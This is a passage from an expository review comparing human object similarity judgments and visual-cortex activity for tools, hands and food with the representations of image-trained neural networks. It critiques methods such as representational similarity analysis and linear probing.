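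The last layer of each network predicted people's arrangements better than almost all the models built from visible features. But the models built from broad or basic categories beat every layer of both networks. Only the narrow categories did badly, presumably because a label like "great dane" separates one picture from the rest but doesn't help predict how similar the others are to each other. Adding either network's features to the full category model did not improve its predictions.

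A network that labels images more accurately does not necessarily predict human similarity judgments better. VGG-16 made about half as many errors as AlexNet on the ImageNet challenge, yet it was no better at predicting these judgments.

The category model has an advantage over any image-trained network because people supplied its categories. Someone who calls a picture a "tool" has already recognised the object and recalled what it is for. The model therefore identifies information the networks lack, but doesn't explain how to get it from pixels. It also doesn't show what role action plays. "Tools" was one of the categories people mentioned, but they could have grouped tools by how they handle them, by what they use them for or just by the shared name.

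### Giving a network the same task as people

A correlation measures how closely a network agrees with people but not which properties the two share. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) looked for those properties by treating VGG-16 as a participant in an odd-one-out experiment. They took the human choices from the 4.7 million in THINGS and gave the network 24,102 photographs of the same 1,854 objects, 13 of each. They then drew 20 million random triplets and calculated the network's choices from the similarities in its penultimate layer.

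They then fitted the same kind of model to both sets of choices. Like the earlier 66-dimension model of the THINGS choices, it describes each object with one non-negative number per dimension, most of them close to zero. The fit began with 150 dimensions and dropped those that applied to hardly any objects, which left 68 for people and 70 for VGG-16. The VGG-16 model captured 84 per cent of the variance in the network's similarities. On a test set of 48 objects, the human model captured 91 per cent of the variance that could be explained given the noise in the judgments.

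Many of the network's dimensions were easy to name. Some reflected meaning, such as food or technology, and others appearance, such as round, green or stringy. Two experts from the laboratory classified every dimension as visual, semantic (about what an object is or what people know about it), mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. They agreed on 82 per cent of the dimensions, and a third rater settled the rest.

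Most of the human dimensions were semantic, and only a few were mixed. VGG-16 had a larger proportion of visual and mixed dimensions. Unclear dimensions were rare in both, with five (7.35 per cent) for people and six (8.57 per cent) for the network. In a separate rating of whether the dimensions made sense, those that did not accounted for 3.8 per cent of the variance in the human model and 8.0 per cent in VGG-16's, according to the study's preprint (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024).

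The experts' ratings are subjective, but a check using a computer model of word meaning gave a similar result. The visual bias also appeared in four other networks: ResNet50, DenseNet, Barlow Twins and CLIP. Barlow Twins learned from photographs without labels, so training on category labels can't be the only cause. CLIP, which learned from captions, had a smaller bias than VGG-16.

### Dimensions that only seem to match

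The similarities from the human and VGG-16 models correlated at 0.55. Mahner and colleagues then paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most strongly. The best pairs correlated at about 0.80, and the correlations declined steadily across the rest. The network's overall agreement with the human similarities depended on many dimensions, since it took 40 of them to account for 95 per cent of it.

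Even well-matched dimensions differed in what they covered. People and the network each had a dimension that seemed to be about animals. The human dimension consistently gave animals high scores, including some that scored very low on the network's dimension. The network's dimension also gave high scores to non-animals such as cages and mesh, possibly because they appear in many photographs of animals, though the study did not test this. Similarly, the human "string" dimension covered string-like things, but the network's also covered other objects, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

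The usual ways of inspecting a network did not reveal these differences. Mahner and colleagues made heat maps of the parts of a photograph that most affected a dimension, generated images that scored as high as possible on it, and edited photographs, for instance by turning a white toilet black. The results mostly fitted the names people had given the dimensions. The differences became clear only when the team looked for pictures that scored high for people and low for the network, or the reverse. A network dimension with a promising name, such as "tool" or "graspable", would need the same check.

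To see which dimensions mattered for actual choices, the team removed them one at a time and measured how much the probability of each choice changed. Across 10 million triplets, the most important dimension was usually semantic for people, but more often visual or mixed for VGG-16. In a sizeable fraction of cases, both made the same choice for different reasons, which odd-one-out accuracy counts as full agreement. For example, a person might group two oranges and leave out a hammer because oranges are food, while a network might do so because they are round.

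Mahner and colleagues name no dimension, for people or for the network, that is about tools or handling. This is only weak evidence that people ignore handling, because the paper discusses only some of the 138 dimensions. The rating scheme also had no category for action. Raters would probably have called a dimension like "things people swing" semantic, or mixed if the objects were also long and thin, so some of the missing "semantic" information could concern action.

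Choosing the triplets at random is a further limitation, because most triplets drawn from 1,854 varied objects mix very different kinds of thing, such as an animal, a vehicle and a vegetable. Few contain two objects that people handle alike and a third that resembles one of them only in appearance. A network could get almost all of these wrong with little effect on its overall score.

### Similarity that changes with the comparison

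An image-trained network normally represents each photograph as one list of numbers, so the distance between two photographs is the same whatever else is on the screen. In 1977, the psychologist Amos Tversky objected to models that treat similarity as distance. Distance is the same in both directions, but people may judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Their judgments also change with the set of things being compared. Tversky proposed that shared features make two objects more similar and unshared features make them less similar, and that how much each feature counts can depend on the comparison.

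Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distance models can answer much of the second objection if the weight of each dimension changes with the context. How an object is handled might get little weight when a racket, a bat and a pan appear among kitchen utensils, and more when they appear among things for hitting a ball. The weights *w*ₖ in Peterson and colleagues' formula work similarly, except that one set applies to a whole collection of photographs.

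*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* tests weights that change from one trial to the next. The judgments come from an earlier experiment in which people saw a query picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. The researchers turned each trial into six triplets of the two chosen pictures and one of the six rejected ones, with the rejected picture as the odd one out and the query as the context.

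In one example, the triplet is a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With no context, the odd one out could be the dog, because the other two are vehicles, or the canoe, because the other two pictures contain animals. When the query was a deer, people left out the canoe. A model with fixed distances left out the dog, as it would for any query.

The context-sensitive model first applies one learned transformation to the features of all the pictures, which gives a new list *x*ᵢ for each picture *i*. It then calculates the similarity of two pictures in context *c* as

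*s*(*i*, *j* | *c*) = *x*ᵢᵀ *A*_c *x*ⱼ

where *A*_c is a table of weights that the model computes from the query picture. If *A*_c has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, this is the ordinary sum of products. With a deer as the query, the table can increase the weight of features that respond to animals and reduce the weight of those that respond to vehicles. To limit the number of things it has to learn, the model compares pictures on only 16 or 32 combinations of their 768 features in any one context.

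The researchers trained the model on about a million triplets and tested it on others, where random guessing would score 33 per cent. They used three networks: ViT, trained on labelled images; DINOv2, trained on images alone; and SigLIP, trained on images with captions. They also used versions of all three that Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues had trained further to match human judgments (*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, 2025).

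| Network | As trained | With one fixed transformation | With weights set by context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| ViT, human-aligned | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |
| DINOv2, human-aligned | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP, human-aligned | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |

Context added 7 to 10 percentage points to what a fixed transformation achieved. The gain was about as large for the human-aligned networks, so context still helped after training on human judgments.

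However, the comparison probably overstates the need for changing weights. Only the context-sensitive model receives the query picture, which people also saw. Because of how the researchers built the triplets, the "odd" picture is always one that people found less like the query than the other two. A much simpler rule could keep every distance fixed and choose the picture farthest from the query as the odd one. Without a test of that rule, it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from changing the weights and how much from knowing the query. The paper acknowledges the related problem that two pictures can both resemble the query without much resembling each other.

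### Missing features or unsuitable weights

A network can fail to match people's similarity judgments because its features lack some information or because that information has too little weight. Changing context does not seem to be the main problem for the THINGS similarities, because Mahner and colleagues' model of people also gives each object a fixed list of numbers, yet it captures 91 per cent of the explainable variance. A fixed list can do this because the similarity of two THINGS objects is averaged over many third objects, which removes most of the effect of any one context. VGG-16's correlation of only 0.55 must therefore come mostly from its features or their fixed weights.

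In Peterson and colleagues' table, the raw features explain 0.37 of the variance, averaged over the six sets, and human reliability is 0.71. Fitted weights close about nine tenths of that gap on new pairs of photographs used in the fitting, but only about a third on new photographs. These fractions are rough because human reliability is not an exact ceiling, and two of the reweighted scores slightly exceed it. The figure for new photographs is the better guide to what the features contain, because weights fitted to particular photographs can make use of their peculiarities.

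The other two thirds may still be in the features. VGG-16 has 4,096 of them, and 120 photographs may be too few to find weights that work for new pictures. The same caution applies to Jozwik and colleagues' result, which rests on fits to 84 pictures. Mahner and colleagues' animal dimension raises a different problem. If one dimension responds to both hamsters and cages, giving it more weight makes hamsters more like other animals but also more like cages. Separating the two requires another feature, which the full layer may or may not contain.

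A fit to overall similarity is a poor test of whether a network lacks features related to handling or has them but gives them too little weight. If a network had a feature that responded to handles people grip with a closed fist, fitting a regression to ratings of animals or vegetables would barely increase the feature's weight, and fitting it to random THINGS triplets would increase it only a little more. The feature would have hardly any effect on the fitted similarities, just as if the network had never learned it.

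## Tests that separate action from appearance

Everyday objects that people handle alike tend to look alike, so a better test of whether a network misses action uses pictures in which action and appearance vary independently. Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues assembled such a set for *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* (December 2025), which compares activity in people's visual cortex with three kinds of network. Action helped organise one part of the cortex, but the team found almost no trace of action in the networks.

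### Pictures matched for shape

The set has 72 grey-scale pictures on a white background, 12 in each of six groups: hands, headless bodies, faces, tools, manipulable objects and non-manipulable objects. The tools can be grasped and used to act on other things, the manipulable objects can only be grasped, and the non-manipulable objects can't be used in either way. The team matched these three groups for overall shape and orientation, and the tools and manipulable objects also for real size. A network that responds only to long, thin things therefore can't separate the tools from the other objects.

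People rated how much action-related information the pictures carry, on a scale from 1 to 7. Hands scored 6.3, tools 5.7, bodies 4.5, faces 3.4, manipulable objects 3.3 and non-manipulable objects, such as beds, 2.9. Manipulable objects were only 0.4 points above non-manipulable ones but 2.4 points below tools. The raters seem to have thought more about whether something is used to act on other things than about whether it can be grasped, so "action" in this study mostly means being an effector.

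### Separate matrices for action, animacy and shape

Another 22 people arranged a random 36 of the pictures on a screen, using Kriegeskorte and Mur's method of repeated arrangements. They placed the pictures by how much people typically use each thing to act directly on another object or surface for the action matrix, and by how animate each thing is for the animacy matrix. The distances between the pictures gave the dissimilarities.

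For the shape matrix, the team calculated an aspect ratio from each outline:

aspect ratio = *P*² / (4π*A*)

Here *P* is the length of the object's perimeter and *A* is its area. A circle scores 1, the lowest possible score. A square scores 1.27, and a strip ten times as long as it is wide scores 3.85. The shape dissimilarity of the square and the strip is the difference between their scores, 2.58.

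The action, animacy and shape matrices are nearly uncorrelated (−0.08 between action and animacy, 0.08 between animacy and shape, and −0.16 between action and shape), so they predict different similarities among the same pictures. For example, a hand is similar to a face in animacy but to a hammer in action.

The action matrix is an imperfect stand-in for human similarity. Like Almeida and colleagues' piles, it comes from instructed judgments, and it covers only one property. People swing a hammer, squeeze a pair of scissors and twist a screwdriver, but the matrix treats the three as nearly the same because all are strong effectors. A network could therefore match the matrix perfectly without encoding anything about how people manipulate objects.

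The shape matrix is also limited because it reduces each outline to one number, which doesn't capture blades, handles or shiny metal. Matching the groups for shape removes only one of the visible differences between tools and other objects.

### An action gradient in the left hemisphere

The team scanned 19 people and excluded one who moved too much, leaving 18. Participants saw each picture for 0.4 seconds and pressed a button when the same picture appeared twice in a row. The team analysed occipitotemporal cortex, a large region of visual cortex that responds to objects. Its lateral part lies on the side of the brain and its ventral part on the underside.

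In left lateral cortex, the areas that prefer bodies, hands, tools and manipulable objects are arranged in that order from the upper back towards the lower front. Neighbouring areas overlap. The proportion of the smaller area's voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that also lay in the larger area was 0.68 for bodies and hands and 0.45 for hands and tools. The area for manipulable objects fell entirely inside the larger one for tools, and non-manipulable objects had no area of their own. The response to objects thus weakened from tools, which people can grasp and use to act on other things, to objects that are only graspable, to objects that are neither.

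In ventral cortex the order was reversed, with non-manipulable objects producing the strongest response and tools the weakest. No area for a body part there overlapped with an area for objects.

The team then used RSA to compare the three matrices with activity in 34 small, overlapping spheres along a line from ventral to lateral cortex. Animacy predicted activity along the whole line. The action matrix predicted activity best in lateral cortex and worst at the point in ventral cortex where animacy predicted it best. Along the line, the shape matrix's fit to activity correlated weakly with the action matrix's fit (0.18), even though the matrices themselves are nearly uncorrelated. The regions that represent action therefore seem to represent elongation too.

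Two further measures separate the two sides of "action". Both use *r*, the correlation between the activity patterns for two groups of pictures:

effector index = *r*(hands, tools) − *r*(hands, manipulable objects)

grasp index = *r*(hands, manipulable objects) − *r*(hands, non-manipulable objects)

If the three correlations were 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 (invented figures), the effector index would be 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 and the grasp index 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. Both terms of each index compare a body part with objects, so the general difference between body parts and objects cancels out. The effector index for hands was positive across left lateral cortex. The grasp index was smaller and was significant only in some places. Neither effect appeared when the team replaced hands with whole bodies or faces, and the effector index for faces was negative.

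The gradient is good evidence that lateral cortex groups hands with the things people use as extensions of them, but the reason is less clear. The team points out that people often see hands and tools together, which could bring the two areas close together even if movement plays no part. Striem-Amit and colleagues found in 2017 that people born without hands have the same overlap between hand and tool areas, so practice in using one's own hands can't be essential.

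As in Caglar and colleagues' experiment, the scans include no similarity judgments. Soltani Tehrani and colleagues found a link between a lateral visual area and odd-one-out choices, so this part of the brain plausibly contributes to judged similarity. But the link doesn't show that the action gradient is responsible for that contribution.

### How a topographic network learns

The team gave the same pictures to three kinds of CNN. The first was ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained to name objects in ImageNet photographs. The second had the same design but was trained to name actions in Moments in Time, a collection of a million short videos. The third was a topographic network, which the team tested in five versions, each trained from different random starting weights.

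The units of a topographic network have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex. In an ordinary CNN, a unit's position reflects only which part of the image it responds to. A CNN like this can have units that prefer hands and units that prefer tools, but nothing in it corresponds to the two groups lying side by side in the brain.

Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization in Early and Higher Ventral Visual Cortex*, built the network that the team used. They started from ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and gave the units in each convolutional layer fixed places on a flat sheet. Units that respond to nearby parts of the picture start out near each other. They sized each layer's sheet using estimates of the surface area of the matching human brain region.

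Training then lowers two kinds of loss at once:

total loss = task loss + Σₖ αₖ SLₖ

The task loss comes from SimCLR, which needs no labels. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The loss falls when the network gives the two copies similar features and gives other photographs different ones. SLₖ is the spatial loss in layer *k*, which falls when nearby units respond more alike than distant units do. The weight αₖ sets how much the spatial loss counts. Margalit and colleagues chose 0.25 for every layer because it gave the best match to the organisation of real cortex.

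With the spatial loss, a linear readout named the objects in 43.9 per cent of photographs, compared with 48.5 per cent for the same network without it. But the sheet also developed patches that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or places, similar in number and size to those in human ventral cortex.

There was some reason to expect an action gradient in Margalit and colleagues' network, even though they designed and tested it as a model of the ventral visual system and people have this gradient only in lateral cortex. Cortinovis's doctoral thesis, *Action-Related Organization of Object Representations in Human Visual Cortex and Topographic Models* (2026), cites work by Finzi and colleagues in which a network trained with one label-free task and a spatial loss reproduced the division of visual cortex into ventral, lateral and dorsal streams. This network reproduced the division better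 than three separate networks, each trained for the task that one stream supposedly performs.

### No match with the action matrix

The action matrix did not significantly predict the similarities in any layer of any network. Animacy was the strongest predictor in most layers, followed by shape, which weakened in the final layers. Among the objects, pictures with similar elongation and orientation ended up close together, whether or not they showed tools.

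The team measured how much units that prefer one group share locations on the topographic network's sheet with units that prefer another. The score is 0 if the two kinds never occur together, 0.5 if their locations are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. Voxel overlap in the brain is measured differently, so values in the table below can be compared only within a column.

| Pair of groups | Left lateral cortex | Topographic network |
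|---|---|---|
| Hands and tools | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Hands and manipulable objects | none | 0.594 |
| Tools and manipulable objects | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| Tools and non-manipulable objects | none | 0.72 |
| Manipulable and non-manipulable objects | none | 0.72 |

In the brain, the hand area overlaps with the area for tools but not with the area for manipulable objects. In the network, hand units overlapped equally with tool units and units for manipulable objects. Tool units shared slightly more locations with units for manipulable objects than with units for non-manipulable ones, but the difference was not significant.

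The network did learn to tell body parts from one another, but it hardly distinguished tools from other objects of the same shape. The 50 units most selective for hands responded more strongly to them than to faces, bodies or objects, while the 50 most selective for tools responded about as strongly to the other two groups of objects.

The effector index was not significant in any layer of any network. The grasp index was significant only in the first four layers of the two ResNet-50s, where the effect was small. Because the effect was absent from the deeper layers, it probably reflects a simple visual detail that the hands happen to share with the manipulable objects.

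Training on actions made little difference. The video-trained network clustered hands separately in its last convolutional layer but did not bring them closer to tools, possibly because its labels were too broad. For example, "opening" can refer to a box or to a person's eyes.

These tests show that being an effector is not among the main properties by which the networks group the pictures. The networks may still contain some information about action. The RSA tests counted a result as significant only below *p* = 0.001, so they could have missed a weak relation, although animacy passed the same threshold easily. RSA also weights all features equally, so it could miss a few dozen features that respond to effectors.

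Three kinds of CNN also don't represent all image-trained networks. The team tested no transformers, for example, and the ResNets share much of their design. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) presents a newer topographic model, Topo-Omni, that goes beyond still images. Its developers used it to predict which video segments would activate particular regions of the human brain, then checked the predictions against scans.

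### Natural photographs

Twelve grey-scale pictures per group is a small sample, and cut-out objects on a white background differ from the colour photographs the networks were trained on. In *Comparing Object Selectivity in Visual Cortex and Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Cortinovis, Hebart and Bracci (2025) instead used 200 natural images of bodies, hands, tools, manipulable objects and non-manipulable objects. They scanned three people in six sessions each and tested five versions of the same topographic network.

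They measured how strongly an area, or a group of units, prefers one category:

selectivity = (*μ*_category − *μ*_others) / (*μ*_category + *μ*_others)

The tool area in left lateral cortex had a selectivity of 0.42, which means that its average response to tools was about 2.4 times its average response to the other pictures. The network's tool units had a selectivity of 0.25, or a ratio of about 1.7, and their preference for tools was not significantly greater than their preference for other inanimate objects. Tools made up 72 per cent of the 25 pictures that most activated the brain's tool area, compared with 48 per cent of the 25 that most activated the network's tool units.

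The researchers also gave the network two kinds of scrambled image. Images made by texture synthesis keep local patterns but break up the overall shape, though the object is often still recognisable. Texforms keep some local features but make the object unrecognisable.

| Preferred category | Visual cortex | Network | Network, texture synthesis | Network, texforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
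| Hands | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Tools | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

Body units kept about half of their selectivity for texforms, so local patterns must account for much of that selectivity. Tool units lost nearly all of their selectivity for texforms but very little for texture-synthesized images. Cortinovis and colleagues suggest that the network has difficulty distinguishing tools because they look so much like other inanimate objects.

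This experiment makes it less likely that the first result depended on the artificial pictures, at least for the topographic network. It does not repeat the whole test, however, because the researchers measured how selectively units respond to tools, not whether the network represents tools and hands as similar. Three people are also too few to show how much the brain results vary from person to person, though each supplied a lot of data.

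### Two clusters for food

Food provides another test because it can be grasped but is not an effector. Cortinovis, Orlandi and colleagues found no significant overlap between the lateral food area and the hand area. In the left lateral food area of their 18 participants, activity patterns for hands were more similar to those for tools than to those for manipulable objects, which repeats the effector result with a different set of pictures.

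In the thesis's tests with the same pictures, all five versions of the topographic network had developed two separate clusters of units that prefer food. One cluster responded strongly to single food items but not to groups of them, while the other responded to both. Cortinovis sees a parallel with the two food areas in the human brain, since the lateral one distinguishes single items from groups and responds more strongly to single items.

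The network's response to colour does not match the human brain's. In people, the ventral food area responded well to food in colour but not to the same food in grey. Both of the network's clusters responded almost equally to both versions. Cortinovis suggests that colour matters to people because it helps them judge whether something is good to eat, which a network has no need to do. A simpler explanation is that SimCLR alters the colours of its training photographs and trains the network to represent the altered versions similarly.

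A network with no experience of eating or grasping can develop a division that resembles the one in the brain, because the pixels are enough to distinguish one apple from a pile of them. Likewise, a cluster that seems to prefer graspable objects might only be responding to single, compact ones.

### Predicting the hand and tool areas

The result of the thesis's last network test seems at first to contradict the others. Cortinovis used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to predict the average responses of several brain areas to 200 colour photographs, with data from three participants. Cortinovis fitted readouts to each photograph's 2,048 features from the layer before the labels, then tested them on photographs left out of the fit. Predictions correlated with measured responses at 0.66 in the left lateral hand area, where the noise ceiling was 0.78, and at 0.51 in the left lateral tool area, where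 it was 0.64.

The same kind of network that showed no effector organisation can predict most of the explainable response in the brain areas where people show it. One reason is that prediction is an easier task. The photographs include hands, bodies, tools, vehicles and buildings, so a readout can predict the hand area's response fairly well just by recognising hands, without representing hands and hammers as alike.

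Another reason is that these photographs were not matched for shape. Cortinovis ran the fitted models on about 2.5 million other photographs to find those with the highest predicted responses. For the left lateral tool area, these included nails, cutlery, paperclips and Swiss Army knives. All were handheld, but many were also metallic and had long handles. Cortinovis warns that the network's features may capture shape and material as a proxy for the action-related properties that the brain area represents.

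That proxy works well in ordinary photographs because effectors often have handles and metal parts. It is much weaker in the shape-matched set, where the networks failed to separate tools from other objects. The same problem affects readouts that predict Almeida and colleagues' manipulation dimensions above chance.

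## What can be read out of a network and what organises it

In *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, action did not organise the similarities between objects in any of the networks tested. A readout can still predict something about handling from the features of similar networks. These results are compatible because representational similarity analysis measures which properties account for most of the differences between objects, while a readout measures whether some weighted sum of the features predicts one chosen property.

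### Predicting 15 dimensions from pictures

Walbrin, Sossounov and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained knowledge about manipulable objects...*, fitted readouts to 15 dimensions of vision, manipulation and function that Almeida and colleagues derived from how people sorted objects into piles. Each of the 80 objects has one score on each dimension. The images were 800 greyscale photographs on a white background, ten of each object.

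For each network, the team took the features from the end of the network (the last layer before the labels, in networks that have labels) and reduced them to 100 principal components. Each component is a weighted sum of the features. The first is the sum on which the pictures vary most, and each later one captures as much as possible of the variance that remains. The team then ran a regression on all 100 components, dropped the one with the weakest coefficient, and repeated this until a set number were left, usually ten. The prediction for a picture is

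*ŷ* = *b*₀ + Σₖ *b*ₖ *c*ₖ

where *c*ₖ is the picture's value on component *k* and *b*ₖ is the fitted coefficient. The measure of success is

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is the human score and *ȳ* the average score. A perfect prediction gives 1, and predicting the average every time gives 0. On pictures left out of the fit, *R*² can also fall below 0.

Walbrin and colleagues got the best predictions from the image encoder of a CLIP model trained on more than two billion image-caption pairs. With ten components, *R*² was between 0.65 and 0.80 for the first dimension of each type (metal versus other materials, power versus precision grip, and cooking versus sports). Later dimensions tended to have lower scores, but all 15 were above chance. The predictions also worked for most dimensions on colour photographs of 63 of the same objects in natural settings.

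The team compared CLIP with four networks trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. Three of them (VGG-16, a deeper CNN called ResNeXt-101, and a vision transformer) predicted every dimension above chance at most component counts. They predicted vision best, then manipulation, then function. AlexNet did poorly throughout, and the team left one of its ten test rounds off the graphs because the result was so poor.

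The team measured what CLIP added to another network by calculating the *R*² of the two together and subtracting the *R*² of the other network alone. CLIP added most for function, less for manipulation and least for vision. The vision transformer has the same design as CLIP's image encoder, so the design can't explain CLIP's advantage. But CLIP was also trained with captions, on far more pictures and on a different task, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

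### New pictures of the same objects

In the main analysis, the regression learned from nine pictures of each object and predicted the scores of the tenth, so every object in the test set had also appeared in training. Since all ten pictures of a hammer have the same score, a readout could do well by recognising the hammer and returning the score it had learned for hammers. A readout that recognised all 80 objects could reach an *R*² of 1 without using any information about grip.

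Researchers who study language models have dealt with the same problem, and they call a readout a "probe". *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) describes a probe that learns no weights. It looks up each word's label in the training set, so it does well as long as the test words also appeared in training.

A linear readout with ten components is less flexible than a look-up table, but a rough calculation suggests that it could still memorise a good deal. Suppose the ten pictures of each object were identical, so that the 80 objects differed along 79 independent components, and each object had a random score. Ten components chosen in advance would explain about 10/79, or 13 per cent, of the variance in those scores. The ten that fit best would explain about half, and the best 50 about 97 per cent. Real pictures of an object differ from one another, which lowers these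 figures, but even random scores could give a fairly high *R*².

Walbrin and colleagues' shuffled baseline does not measure this effect. They kept the readout's predictions unchanged and compared them with 5,000 random reorderings of the 80 scores. This test shows that the predictions match the actual scores better than shuffled ones, but a readout that had memorised the objects would pass it too. In the idealised case above, even a readout fitted to random scores would pass easily.

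A better baseline would refit the readout to each set of shuffled scores, with all ten pictures of an object sharing the same wrong score. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced this kind of check for language models. It calls the difference between performance on the real task and the random one selectivity. If a network's readout reached 0.60 for grip and 0.45 for shuffled grip (invented figures), only the 0.15 difference would be due to grip.

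Above-chance prediction is therefore weak evidence that the three ImageNet-trained networks represent manipulation. The networks predicted vision better than manipulation and function, which is more informative because a readout that only recognised objects should predict all 15 dimensions about equally well. This difference suggests that their features reflect how objects look more closely than how people handle them.

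Holding out whole objects would prevent a readout from succeeding by memorising them. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) makes this argument for a study of letter counting in which no word appeared in both training and test. Walbrin and colleagues tried training on 79 objects and testing on the remaining one. They describe the results as similar but preferred to hold out pictures because that reduced overfitting. In some cases, holding out an object gave very poor fits with larger numbers of components. Memorisation would produce this pattern, because what a readout has memorised about 79 objects does not help it with another.

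### Twenty unseen objects

The strongest test used 20 objects outside the original 80. These objects had no scores, so Walbrin and colleagues collected them from 31 new people, about ten for each of the three leading dimensions. As in Almeida and colleagues' experiment, participants first learned a dimension from some of the original objects. They then judged which end of the dimension each new object was closer to, 24 times per object. An object's score was the percentage of choices for one end.

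Readouts trained on CLIP's features for the original objects predicted these scores with an *R*² of 0.71 for the vision dimension, 0.55 for manipulation and 0.24 for function. All three results were above chance when the team shuffled scores between objects and kept each object's ten pictures together, which is the right test because the 200 pictures have only 20 independent scores. The low *R*² for function may partly reflect the choice of objects, since many had no clear connection with cooking or sports.

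Memorised scores can't explain the 0.55 for manipulation, so CLIP's features contain information that predicts whether people use a power or a precision grip on a new object. Walbrin and colleagues suggest that CLIP learns hand postures and relative sizes from its training images, and facts about handling from captions that describe, for instance, using tweezers to pull out a splinter. But they report this test only for CLIP, so it doesn't show that the features of a network trained on labelled photographs contain the same information.

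Even when a readout predicts grip on new objects, it may rely on a property that is only correlated with grip. Big, heavy objects usually need a power grip, so if a network represents size, a readout could predict grip from that alone. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) describe a similar problem in *Seeing What Tastes Good*. They fitted readouts for 278 attributes of the THINGS objects, such as "is dangerous", and tested them on objects left out of the fit. Networks trained only on images did about as well as language models, even on attributes related to function. But a readout for "tastes good" can succeed by recognising food. For CLIP's image features, readouts worked better when more of an attribute's objects belonged to one broad category, with a correlation of 0.59.

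Oneata and colleagues also fitted readouts to an untrained network with random weights. It scored 15.4 points above guessing, compared with 29.0 for a network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet labels and 48.4 for CLIP. A readout can thus find some useful information in almost any transformation of the pixels, so an untrained network is a better baseline than guessing.

### A feature with 1 per cent of the variance

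A property can be easy to read out of a network and still have almost no effect on how similar the network's representations of objects are. In this invented example, a network represents four objects with two features. One feature has a large value for long objects, and the other has a slightly higher value for objects people hold in a power grip.

| Object | Grip | Elongation feature | Grip feature |
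|---|---|---|---|
| rolling pin | power | 10 | 1 |
| pencil | precision | 10 | 0 |
| tennis ball | power | 0 | 1 |
| marble | precision | 0 | 0 |

The elongation feature has a variance of 25 and the grip feature has a variance of 0.25, about 1 per cent of the total. A readout that uses only the grip feature classifies every grip correctly. But the squared distance between the rolling pin and the pencil is 1, while the squared distance between the rolling pin and the tennis ball is 100. Of these three objects, the network therefore picks the ball as the odd one out, while a person who compares grips picks the pencil. Their choices also differ on the other three triplets, so they never match.

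Multiplying the grip feature by 20 changes all four answers. The rolling pin is now 400 from the pencil and still 100 from the ball, so the pencil is the odd one out. Putting both features on a common scale would also help here, but not in a network where 99 features follow elongation and one follows grip.

A feature's share of the variance also depends on the pictures. If the only pictures were of the rolling pin and the pencil, the grip feature would account for all the variance. Walbrin and colleagues' pictures all showed manipulable objects. The pictures in the action topography study included faces and bodies, so animacy could account for much of the variance and leave a smaller share for handling. The two studies also tested different properties. For example, a pencil and a hammer need different grips, but both are effectors.

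*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a real network can have such a weak but usable feature. A small network learned to output two properties of a list of 0s and 1s, one easy to compute and one hard, and did so perfectly on new lists. In its penultimate layer, the easy property accounted for over half of the variance and the hard one for only about 5 per cent. By RSA, the network was very similar to networks trained on the easy property alone and very different from those trained on the hard one alone, although it performed both tasks equally well.

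The gap arises partly because networks learn easy properties first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that the gap narrowed when a network was trained on the hard property first, and that convolutional networks and transformers have similar biases. The paper suggests that if brains have the same bias, a model could explain most of the variance in brain activity and still miss the most complex signals.

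Lampinen and colleagues trained their network to compute the hard property. ImageNet training does not reward a network for representing grip, so their result shows that a network could contain a weak grip feature, but not that image-trained networks do.

Walbrin and colleagues' analysis of CLIP found that the later human dimensions relied mostly on the sixth component onwards, as the low-variance explanation predicts. But the first few dimensions of each type, which for manipulation start with power or precision grip, regularly depended on at least two of the first five components. For manipulable objects in CLIP, information about grip is therefore probably not confined to low-variance components. No single component closely resembled any human dimension, so even in this case grip is one of several influences on the main differences between pictures.

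### Three diagnoses

When a network's similarities don't reflect how people handle objects, the information about handling may be missing from the image, the network may not extract it, or the network may extract it but give it little weight. The unfitted similarities look the same in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires other tests.

| Diagnosis | People shown a picture of an unfamiliar object | Readout tested on new objects |
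|---|---|---|
| Not in the image | can't tell how to handle it | fails |
| In the image but not extracted | can tell | fails |
| Extracted but given little weight | can tell | succeeds |

The objects need to be unfamiliar because people who recognise a hammer already know how to swing it. If people could work out how to handle a new object only after picking it up, the information would not be in the image. This is likely for some properties, such as whether a closed box is heavy or whether a lid twists or pulls off. A picture of a familiar object can be enough to identify it, but the knowledge of how to use it has to come from elsewhere. CLIP can get some of that knowledge from captions, so its success doesn't prove that pixels alone would be enough.

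An image probably contains much of the information about grip, because it shows an object's size, handles and outline, which limit how a hand can close around it. Participants in Xu and colleagues' study could describe how they would grasp wooden blocks that nobody had ever used, although a fair test would also check those descriptions against real grasps.

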